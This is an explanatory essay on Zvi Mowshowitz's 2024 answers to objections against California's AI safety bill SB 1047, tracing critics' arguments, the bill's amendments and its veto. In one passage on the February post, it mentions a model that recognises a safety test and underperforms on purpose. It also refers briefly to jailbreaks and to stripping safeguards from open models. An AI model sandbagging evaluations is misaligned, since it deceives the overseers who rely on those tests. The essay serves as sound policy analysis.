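# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 Answers to Objections to California's SB 1047

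## The bill, its critics and the May 2024 post

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter known for its very long weekly round-ups of AI news. On 2 May 2024 he published *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (the May post), one of the most detailed defences of the bill, in which he tried to answer every objection he could find.

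State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried the bill. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised "common-sense safety standards" for developers of the most powerful systems, with no such duties for startups working on weaker ones. The spring 2024 text focused on "hazardous capability", a model's capacity to enable mass casualties, $500 million of specified damage or comparable harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would collect developers' filings and issue guidance, and a public computing cluster named CalCompute would serve startups and researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a 38-page staff analysis, lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety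 Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill.

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". In the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures how much computing went into a model.) A model was also covered if its developer used enough computing to expect the same performance as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A "derivative model" was a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or an existing model combined with other software. Many derivatives come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (the weights)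 are free to download, run and modify.

### The February post and Dean Ball

Mowshowitz first reviewed the bill in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), published in February, a week after the bill was introduced. He mildly supported it because he thought it was a good-faith effort and helpful on net, with little burden on anyone far from the frontier.

Most of Mowshowitz's complaints were that the bill was too weak, and he concluded, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can." A developer could establish a model's safety by predicting that it would score below some existing model on benchmarks. He saw four ways for this to fail: someone might hold the scores down on purpose or compare them with a rival's inflated ones, the model might recognise the test and underperform, the prediction might be wrong, or the benchmarks might not measure what matters. He also noted that developers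 had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, which would be little use in a real emergency.

The second half of the post answered Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Hoover Institution, whose *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) argued that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball argued that because the bill covered any model that matched the performance of the largest models, a startup that achieved this more cheaply would have the same duties, and much of what open-model developers do is find cheaper methods. To avoid those duties, the startup would have to rule out, before training, that its model could help cause a catastrophe, which Ball doubted anyone could do. As an illustration, he had GPT-4 write a password-reset email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant. A hacker could use the email to phish the staff,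 and GPT-4 had no way of telling whether the request came from one. Ball argued that open models made the problem worse because users can disable their safety features.

Mowshowitz replied that at most three existing models met the definition (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude) and that none of them was open. He added that most open models were derivatives, and that derivatives were fine. He read the safety finding before training as an escape clause. A developer who could make the finding skipped the other requirements, and one who could not was still free to train the model and test it afterwards.

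In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), Ball accepted, for the sake of argument, that derivative models were exempt, and conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", the large base models on which others build. But he argued that the freedom to modify a base model is of little use if nobody can lawfully release one. He was concerned about the coming years. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, and he saw no reason they would stop short of GPT-4. Mowshowitz had named Meta and Mistral as the firms that might soon have to worry. Ball pointed out that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old that almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

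The February post had accused critics of assuming that officials enforce every law to the letter, but Ball saw no other practicable way to analyse a bill on a subject with so little case law. He argued that courts narrow statutes only through litigation, which can bankrupt a young company first, and that if enforcement is discretionary, the outcome depends on who has the discretion. He complained that Mowshowitz had never mentioned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in jail for perjury, though he granted that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood. He saw a deeper disagreement behind the dispute, about whether AI threatens human existence. He did not oppose all regulation, and had written in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models.

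The bill's text supports Ball on what developers had to do before training. A developer without a safety finding had to meet a long list of duties before it could start. One, which Ball had quoted in his first piece, was not to train while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Mowshowitz had missed that clause when he wrote in February that no one was telling developers they could not train, "unless I am missing something". On open models, the two men were mostly answering different questions. Mowshowitz was right that the bill banned no open model that existed at the time, but Ball was asking about future models.

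### The surge in late April

The bill then moved quietly for some weeks, clearing the Senate Judiciary Committee 9-0 on 2 April and the Governmental Organization Committee 11-0 on 23 April. Then the objections came all at once, "across Twitter and Substack", as Mowshowitz put it in his *Asterisk* magazine article *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

A claim that the legislature had fast-tracked the bill prompted the May post, which calls the claim disputed and seemingly incorrect. The history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) does not support the claim. By 2 May the bill had been public for twelve weeks and had gone through two policy committees, and it still had to go through the Appropriations Committee.

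Ball wrote about the bill again in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) said the bill's basic mechanism was to make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. This was nearly accurate for one option under the bill, but developers were free to decline that option.

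### The flow chart

Mowshowitz's main answer to such descriptions was a flow chart for a developer who wants to train a model. Wiener had just amended the bill it was based on, replacing the old "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption" on 16 April and amending the bill again on 30 April, two days before the May post.

The definitions quoted in the post are identical in both versions of the bill, so they don't show which one Mowshowitz was reading. One detail suggests it was the later one. Under the 16 April text, a developer who has finished training must still test whether it "can make a positive safety determination", a phrase left over from the old wording. In the 30 April text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the test is whether "a limited duty exemption applies", which is closer to the flow chart's wording that an exemption "now applies". This is weak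 evidence, but the duties are the same in both versions and nothing in the chart depends on which one he read.

The bill requires nothing of a developer whose model will stay under 10^26 FLOP and below the 2024 state of the art. In May 2024, this described nearly every developer. Mowshowitz put the threshold above GPT-4 and the Gemini models of the time, and among open models he thought only Meta's planned Llama-3 400B might reach it.

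Mowshowitz wrote that someone who builds on an existing model also has to do "nothing at all", because all requirements fall on the original developer. This was mostly true of the California Legislature's April text, which required a safety plan, testing and certification of compliance only for a covered model "that is not a derivative model". But the claim was a little too strong, because the clauses on re-evaluating safeguards and reporting safety incidents lacked that qualifier, and the original developer had to set "reasonable requirements" for people building derivatives. The Legislature's 5 June text confined the reporting clause to developers of nonderivative models.

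The **limited duty exemption** was an optional certification that a covered model lacked hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. It lifted most of the duties. A developer could claim it before training if the new model would score lower than another model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. That other model had to be one that already held an exemption or a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The chart leaves out "manifestly" and the condition that goes with it. The developer certified the basis for the claim under penalty of perjury.

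The chart also overstates the bill's protection for honest mistakes. According to the chart, a developer has 30 days to report an error and stop operating the model until it complies with the other duties, after which the developer is "fully in the clear". In the bill, those 30 days ran from the end of training, so the clause did not cover an error that surfaced six months later. The developer's position then depended on whether the exemption had been reasonable. It was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, meaning one already identified by a comparable developer, the Frontier Model Division or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

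**Covered, without an exemption.** Here the real duties began. Before training, the developer had to:

- protect the weights against theft, misuse and accidental release
- be able to shut the model down
- follow guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practice
- write and carry out a safety and security protocol, a plan setting out the tests for hazardous capability, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown

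The bill also required developers to give the Division a copy of the protocol, review it every year and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out. It kept the duty not to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. Mowshowitz's chart omits this duty, as did the February post.

After training the model, the developer had to test it. If the tests went well, the developer could claim the exemption at this point by submitting its methods and results. If not, it could still release the model if it put in place reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause critical harm, and made the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. If an unreasonable risk remained even then, it could not release the model. Afterwards, it had to re-evaluate the model periodically, submit a yearly certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology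 officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. It did not have to wait for the state's approval at any stage.

The chart is imprecise in places, but its central claim, that nobody needed an exemption to train a model, is correct. The critics' mistake was somewhat understandable, because the bill required every developer of a new covered model to determine, before training, whether it could make the safety finding until an amendment on 16 April changed "shall" to "may".

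The exemption lasted about two months. The 5 June text kept it, but the 20 June version removed it, requiring every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training, however far behind the frontier the model was. This undid one of the May post's reassurances, that companies training covered models short of the state of the art would find exemptions ever easier to get. A narrower definition of a covered model, introduced on 5 June with a $100 million cost test, provided some of the same relief by covering fewer models.

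### How the post sorted the objections

The May post treats some objections as helpful. Quintin Pope and Jon Askonas, among others, had noticed that the definition of a derivative model set no limit on how much further training someone could add. John Pressman proposed weighing a model's benefits against its harms. He argued that any technology with enough users will help some criminals, so a fixed limit on harm is in practice a limit on impact. Mowshowitz liked the idea but not Pressman's precedent, the Federal Trade Commission, because it acts after the fact and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. He thought any such assessment would have to come before release, as an alternative route alongside the bill's own.

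Mowshowitz attributed other objections to critics not reading the bill or not knowing how law works in practice. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill threatened researchers, but it applied only to those training covered models. Brian Chau had said it made a paperwork mistake a felony. Perry Metzger made a more extreme claim, predicting that California's AI industry would shut down, and Mowshowitz offered to bet against that.

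Redrafting could not resolve one conflict. Some critics wanted to be free to train highly capable future models and release the weights. In Mowshowitz's telling, they saw that ordinary safety requirements might make this impossible, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a released model, so they proposed having no requirements. He added that many of them had long said they expected little catastrophic risk from future AI, and given that belief the position is at least consistent. He wrote that when he asked opponents what they would do instead, they usually offered nothing. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, however, proposed regulating how people use models and leaving development alone. Mowshowitz thought this unworkable because once a dangerous capability is on the internet, the only options left are punishment afterwards or mass surveillance. From the other side, Akash Wasil and Holly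 Elmore complained that the bill was too weak.

Mowshowitz's sorting is partly an argument against people who read the bill literally and assume hostile enforcement. Yet critics exposed the flaw in the derivative-model definition by taking the wording at face value and following it to an absurd result. Mowshowitz presumed that courts would never reach that result, but he wanted the wording fixed anyway. Later in the post he calls imagining a hostile state "an excellent exercise" for anyone judging a new law.

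He proposed two main amendments. The first would treat a model as new, and its latest developer as responsible, once further training exceeded 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The second would measure how much harder a harm would be to cause if only safe covered models were available, rather than if no covered model were available, as in the bill. The 5 June text includes both ideas in altered form.

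Mowshowitz wrote that it would be surprising if the post contained no mistakes of its own. The post persuaded at least one prominent sceptic, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he now thought SB 1047 was "actually a pretty good bill".

### Timeline

The versions listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and the votes and summaries at CalMatters give this sequence for 2024:

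- **7 February:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **21 May:** The Senate passes it, 32-1.
- **5 June:** Amendments add the $100 million cost test.
- **20 June:** Amendments remove the limited duty exemption.
- **3 July:** Amendments add a yearly outside audit, to start in 2028.
- **19 and 22 August:** The last amendments drop the Frontier Model Division, bring the audits forward to 2026 and replace certification under penalty of perjury with a statement to the Attorney General.
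- **28 August:** The Assembly passes the bill, 48-16.
- **29 August:** The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30-9.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes it, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people use them.

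## Liability, the definition of harm and the standard of safety

Many critics thought SB 1047 would make developers liable for whatever people did with their models. Jeremy Howard argued that large models are general-purpose tools that can be used for good or bad, and that the bill would expose their developers to unreasonable liability. Mowshowitz called this "essentially a hallucination". Other bills had proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was, but SB 1047 made a developer liable only if it had broken one of the bill's duties. Most of those duties concerned hazardous capabilities, so much depended on which capabilities counted as hazardous.

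### Pope's cybercrime example

Quintin Pope imagined a developer who releases an innocuous model for writing emails, and fraudsters who then attach malware to those emails. He also used the FBI's estimate that internet crime did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If the damage stays at that level, and the 5% of criminals who use whichever open model is the most capable at the time cause 5% of it, the model plays a part in $625 million of crime a year, which is over the bill's $500 million threshold. Any developer could predict this before release. Pope concluded that the bill would in effect ban every open model that improved on the existing ones, even if the model did not add to the damage.

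Whether the $625 million counts depends on the list of harms. The California Legislature's April text listed four kinds, and the California Legislature's final text (the enrolled bill) kept all four in revised form:

| Kind of harm | April text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same |
| Cyberattacks | $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from such attacks, if the model conducts them or gives precise instructions |
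| Autonomous crime | $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Other | Other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity" | Other "grave harms" to public safety and security "of comparable severity" |

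Attacks on hospitals or power plants could fall under the second kind of harm, but ordinary email fraud could count only under the last, which covers other harms of "comparable severity". Mowshowitz argued that this phrase cannot refer to cost alone, because if $500 million of any damage were enough, the entries for cyberattacks and autonomous crime would be pointless. He took it to mean something as acute as the other harms, such as a very large riot. He allowed that many small harms might also add up, but the total would have to be in the billions, counting only damage that would not have happened without the model. On that reading, the harm in Pope's example would not qualify, because $625 million is too little and Pope assumes that all of the damage would have happened anyway.

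In the comments under the May post, one reader objected that the bill never defined severity, so a court might well take it to mean cost. Another found Mowshowitz's argument fairly persuasive but wanted to hear from a lawyer. The first reader replied that a court could avoid the argument by deciding that the last entry covered both worse harms that cost less and milder harms that cost more. That reading would give the specific entries a purpose but leave the last one with no real limit.

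Mowshowitz showed that $500 million is not enough by itself, but the bill does not specify how much more a court should require, and his figure of billions is his own. The objector seems right on that narrow point. Still, Mowshowitz's reading is more natural, since it is a stretch to put a year's worth of scam emails in the same class as a nuclear attack.

He suggested writing it into the bill by requiring that the harm be acute and concentrated, and by stating that a general gain in productivity would not count just because criminals also benefited. The California Legislature adopted neither clause and left "severity" undefined. It did narrow the cyberattack entry to models that carry out an attack or give precise instructions, and an email writer does neither. In its 5 June text, it also adopted his minor suggestion to index the $500 million to inflation. Like Pope, *Thoughts on SB 1047*,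 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the bar low, calling it "somewhat too low", though not a terrible choice.

### The comparison with other models

In the April text, a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning any covered model and not just the one the criminal had used. Mowshowitz explained why with two imaginary companies, Acme and Zenith, that each release a model that is good at attacking critical infrastructure. Criminals use both. If liability depended on what would have happened without Acme's model alone, Acme could say that the criminals would have used Zenith's. Zenith could say the same about Acme's, and neither company would be liable. Neither can use that defence if the comparison is with a world that has no covered models.

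A test that imagines a world without any covered models catches too much. If these models make every kind of work easier, a gang that uses one for payroll and email will find crime harder without it. Mowshowitz therefore proposed imagining a world that still had the covered models known to be safe. If a safe model can run the payroll, doing so is not a hazardous capability. Acme and Zenith still cannot excuse themselves by pointing to each other's models, because neither model is safe.

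Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines the two. Under the April text, the combination was a derivative of A's model, so A had duties concerning harm from it. Foster thought A was clearly not at fault. Mowshowitz replied that his amendment would protect A, since C could have used another safe model instead.

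Read literally, the amendment does not do this. It compares the harm with what people could do using only safe models, and B's model is not safe. The combination is much more dangerous than safe models alone, so A has still enabled a hazardous derivative. Mowshowitz did say that a further clause might be necessary.

One commenter, evidently Foster, since he wrote that he had raised this case, welcomed the amendments but doubted that patching was a sound method. He thought there were probably more such cases and that the drafters shouldn't have to think of them all in advance. He preferred a general duty for developers to ensure that training or releasing a model did not, at the margin, make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. This one rule would deal with the email model, the payroll and the combination. But it would bring back the problem of Acme and Zenith, because once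 anyone can download Zenith's dangerous model, releasing Acme's makes little difference at the margin.

The legislature first tried something close to Mowshowitz's version. The California Legislature's 5 June text made the comparison with a world without any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so models that qualified for the exemption were treated as safe. The 20 June amendments removed both the exemption and the comparison. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the comparison could exclude too much from the bill. They gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, which might not be covered because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant only to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced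 the comparison with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The staff called the exclusion imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

The enrolled bill has three exclusions:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives
- harm from a combination of a covered model with another model or program, unless the covered model added materially to what the other one could do
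- harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model

The second exclusion settles Foster's case in his favour. The first exclusion is narrower than the June version. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a model which pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers would still be covered, because an ordinary person could not do that.

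Mowshowitz got only part of what he wanted. For information, the enrolled bill went back to a baseline with no covered models, not even safe ones. Suppose ten covered models that everyone considers safe already explain some piece of chemistry that no website explains clearly. The developer of an eleventh model could not use the first exclusion, even though a criminal could have asked any of the other ten.

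That developer would have to argue that its model did not "materially enable" the harm. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (the August guide), published on 20 August, Mowshowitz takes the phrase to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. He thought courts would probably have read "enabled" alone the same way, so he saw the addition of "materially" as mostly a clarification. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. This is close to the marginal test in the comment and has the same weakness, because the bill does not specify what a court should do when Acme points to Zenith.

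### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Under the April text, a developer without an exemption needed a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. Jessica Taylor saw no way for any developer to give this assurance in good faith, because nobody knew how to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. She thought it would be better to abandon the bill or ban training covered models altogether.

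Mowshowitz agreed that users can jailbreak models. He argued that developers should therefore assume users will get past the safeguards, and should have experts in the dangerous fields test the model in that state. For an open-weight model, they should assume that a malicious user will start by stripping out the safeguards. Any assurance of safety then has to rest on what the model cannot do. He believed he could already give that assurance for GPT-4, Claude 3 and the Gemini models of the time. A future model might fail this standard, and he thought catching such models was part of its purpose.

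Mowshowitz also argued that reasonable assurance, a term from auditing, means a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. He cited an answer from Claude Opus, an AI model, which he said matched his own understanding. But the April text supported Taylor more than Mowshowitz acknowledged. To get the exemption, or to design the tests in the protocol, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, which sounds much more like proof.

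The 5 June text replaced this phrase with "reasonable assurance" and added that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The change confirmed Mowshowitz's reading, but it also suggests that the old wording needed fixing.

In August the standard changed again, to "reasonable care". Calvin described this as the most common standard in existing tort law, and said the amendment reflected the fact that models can behave in unexpected ways. The Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in its spring analysis that California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

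The difference between assurance and care matters most to a developer that tests its model diligently and still can't tell whether it is safe, because that developer cannot give assurance but may well have taken care. The change therefore answers Taylor's objection by requiring less of developers. Mowshowitz called it "a more relaxed standard" in the August guide. The enrolled bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

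John Pressman had wanted developers to count a model's benefits, but neither standard required this. In Mowshowitz's version, a developer that could show its model lacked hazardous capabilities would not have to weigh benefits against dangers, because the benefits would be presumed greater. Any other developer would have to document the dangers and weigh the benefits against them. He wanted similar models to be assessed as a group, because otherwise Acme and Zenith would each look harmless compared with the other.

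The legislature did not take this up. The words "unreasonable risk" might have let a court consider benefits, but the factors the enrolled bill lists for judging a developer's care all concern how the developer managed risk.

### Good faith and lawsuits

The May post claims that even after a catastrophe, a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions is "a complete defense". The California Legislature's April text does not support this. It protected good-faith errors only in claims to the limited duty exemption, and only if the developer reported them in time. The section on lawsuits does not mention good faith. A developer without an exemption had to put reasonable safeguards in place, so a careless safeguard would fall short even if the developer had acted in good faith.

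Mowshowitz was closer to the bill's text when he answered Howard's worry about "well-intentioned developers", writing that being well-intentioned is irrelevant and that what matters is whether a developer meets the requirements. His conclusion often holds because a developer whose precautions really were reasonable would usually have met them, not because the developer acted in good faith.

In the enrolled bill, four considerations bear on whether a developer took reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. These are "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed a win.

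In the May post, Mowshowitz also suggested that the bill might shield developers from other lawsuits, since they could point to the rules they had followed, but he wasn't sure how well this would work. At most, a developer could have used its compliance as evidence that it had been careful. Compliance could not have given it immunity, because the duties in both the April text and the enrolled bill add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

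Mowshowitz was right that only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the safety duties. But his summary of the consequences, a civil penalty proportional to training cost and "That is it", omitted other remedies. Under the April text, a court could also award damages to people who had suffered harm, add punitive damages and order a full shutdown of the model. He does mention compensation for actual harm elsewhere in the post. The enrolled bill kept both kinds of damages and voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

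Damages could easily have been a larger threat than the penalties. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the model's cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and from June onwards only the cost of computing counted. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster.

The April version of the bill let the Attorney General seek a penalty for any violation, even one that hurt nobody. The August amendments allowed penalties for safety violations only if there was actual harm to people or property, or an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that ignored its own protocol without causing such harm or risk might face a court order to change its practices, but no fine. This change answered complaints about premature enforcement, and it clearly weakened the bill.

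### Perjury

Ball and Brian Chau both objected to the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Mowshowitz replied that perjury means lying, so a mistake on a form doesn't count, and that prosecutors rarely prosecute even people who lie. He counted 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 federal criminal cases. For California in 2022, he found nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco.

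The legal point is sound, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the California number also appears to cover federal cases, whereas state prosecutors would have handled perjury under a state law. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the rarity of prosecutions, arguing that if the government ignores an offence 99 percent of the time, it can save the charge for people it wants to punish for other reasons.

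Calvin wrote that after the August amendments dropped the perjury penalty, existing law on false documents would apply to developers' statements of compliance. Chau was still wrong to claim that the earlier bill made a paperwork mistake a felony. The change removed a penalty that honest developers had little reason to fear but that might have deterred dishonest ones.

### The Frontier Model Division and Anthropic's amendments

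In the May post, Mowshowitz denied that the bill created a new regulatory agency, though he said it created the Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. He meant that the Division could not license models or hold up a release. But it had real power, since developers without an exemption had to follow its guidance and it could charge them fees. He conceded that open-ended guidance was a good reason to be wary.

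In August the legislature abolished the Division and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board of nine members. The agency could issue binding rules for auditors, but developers only had to "consider" its safety guidance. The legislature came closer here than in any other August change to admitting that the critics had a point about the state's discretion.

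Many of the August amendments came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic had written to the legislature offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. In the August guide, Mowshowitz considered some of the changes clear improvements and others compromises that weakened the bill's protections to meet objections. He still called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". By then he thought the bill mainly added transparency to existing law, by requiring developers to publish their protocols and test results, explain their choices and submit to yearly audits.

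## Derivative models and open weights

Mowshowitz's largest concession in the May post was that the bill's spring 2024 text set no limit on how much further training a derivative model could have. He imagined a company, Acme, that starts from Meta's planned Llama-3 400B and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold for a covered model, until it performs like a future GPT-5. The resulting model, Acme-5, would still count as a derivative of Llama-3 even though Acme did most of the training, so Meta would be responsible for what Acme-5 can do and Acme would have no duties.

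This was bad for both sides of the debate. A company could avoid the bill by starting from any open model, however harmless, and a company that released an open model became responsible for whatever others built from it. A commentator writing as xlr8harder added that, arguably, nobody could release even untrained weights, which are random numbers.

### Where responsibility passes to the fine-tuner

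Mowshowitz's amendment would have shifted responsibility once fine-tuning used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower, though he offered 10 and 50 percent as alternatives. The amendments of 16 May did not change the definition of a derivative model. The California Legislature's 5 June text stopped treating a model as a derivative if its fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original, but it did not include the 10^26 FLOP limit.

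In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called this "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". He did not claim to have caused the change. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, had also made a similar suggestion.

The 5 June wording specified when a model stopped being a derivative, but not when it became a covered model in its own right. If someone added 3×10^25 FLOP of training to a model trained with just over 10^26, the result would not be a derivative. It would be a covered model if the original training counted towards its total, but if not, nobody would be responsible for it.

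The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed this gap in its 20 June amendments by replacing the percentage with a fixed amount of compute. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 FLOP now created a new covered model and became its developer. July summaries of the bill by the law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley (2024) give the same figure, which remained in the final bill.

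The committee's staff also found a loophole that the May post had missed. The definition didn't require a derivative to belong to someone else, so a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the copy was exempt. The amendments made developers responsible for derivatives as well as for the models they had trained.

The table shows how much fine-tuning it took, under each rule, to make the fine-tuner responsible:

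| Compute used to train the original (FLOP) | Mowshowitz's proposal | 5 June text | 20 June text and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| 4×10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3×10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 |

The two rules are nearly the same for the smallest covered models. Their thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and for any larger model the fixed amount makes the fine-tuner responsible sooner. For a 10^27 FLOP model, the fine-tuner becomes responsible at 3 percent of the original compute, compared with 10 percent under Mowshowitz's proposal. The later text was therefore more lenient toward developers of very large open models than he had proposed.

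The committee's staff still doubted that developers could meet the standard. The developer of a model just over the threshold had to guarantee its safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the original compute, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The second figure is one 65-millionth of the first. This suggests that the 3×10^25 threshold had little to do with how easily someone could alter a model, though it does not establish how much fine-tuning is dangerous, because a model's behaviour can change without it gaining a dangerous capability. The staff's remedy was to let regulators revise the compute thresholds from 2027.

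### The $10 million floor

The August amendments added a second condition, that fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model. Calvin presented this as protection for the open-source community, since anyone who spent less had no obligations and no agency could change the figure. Only a fine-tuner's own compute counted toward the threshold, because a downloaded model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning. Calvin expected existing legal doctrines to stop groups from splitting a large training run to stay under the threshold.

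The $10 million floor would probably have made little difference at 2024 prices. In June, Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips, so 3×10^25 FLOP would cost $21 million to $33 million, well above the floor. But in the August guide, Mowshowitz expected the cost of 3×10^25 FLOP to fall below $10 million by the start of 2027. After that, the floor would determine who was responsible, and $10 million would pay for more and more fine-tuning as computing became cheaper.

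According to the guide, the original developer would have remained responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. If so, this threshold would have protected people who fine-tune open models by holding the companies that release those models responsible for ever larger modifications.

The enrolled bill's wording does not quite support the guide's reading. Section 22602(f)(3) defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $1 million fine-tune is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This definition is odd because it leaves out the cheap modifications that most worried the bill's supporters.

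Calvin's overview explains why small fine-tuners have no duties, but not why their models would fall outside the definition of a derivative. Pillsbury, another law firm, left the cost condition out of its summary of that definition. The California Legislature's 22 August text has the same wording, so clerks did not introduce the problem when they prepared the final copy. It was most likely a drafting mistake. The definition of a covered model needed the words "exceeds ten million dollars", and the drafters seem to have repeated them in the definition of a derivative, which needed the opposite condition.

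A court might well have reached Mowshowitz's result anyway, since the enrolled bill called for a liberal reading to serve its purposes. Other clauses also applied to cheap fine-tuning. A developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, whatever its cost. The original model could also have "materially enabled" a harm someone caused with a cheap fine-tune, regardless of the fine-tune's own legal status. Still, a developer sued over a cheap fine-tune would have had a decent textual argument.

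### The shutdown clause

Some critics, including Kevin Lacker, thought the bill's shutdown requirement would also ban open models. Developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, and they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Mowshowitz replied that the definition covered only copies within a person's "custody, control, or possession". Those words would be pointless if a developer had to shut down every copy in the world.

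Mowshowitz's reading was the natural one, but the bill's spring text did not specify whose custody it meant. The 5 June text named the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a standard licence without negotiating, as users of open models generally do. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was needlessly hard to interpret, so the Assembly committee rewrote the definition of shutdown. Its version limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but left that phrase out of the entry for the covered model itself.

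The enrolled bill has the phrase in both places and counts an unmodified copy as a derivative. The duty therefore did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer, as Mowshowitz had maintained since February. Calvin noted that the August amendments also removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies a court could order.

Mowshowitz was right about this clause but unhappy with it. He thought it gave open models special treatment by excusing their developers from a safety requirement because they could not meet it. The duty to report safety incidents was similarly limited to derivatives that the developer controlled.

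The enrolled bill's ban on unsafe releases was more serious for open-weight developers because it also covered risks from derivative models and was not limited to copies the developer controlled.

### The blank book

Nick Moran objected to holding developers responsible for derivatives at all. He compared it to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. In his view, a developer that takes care not to teach its model any chemistry is like the seller of a blank book if someone else then fine-tunes the model on chemical weapons manuals.

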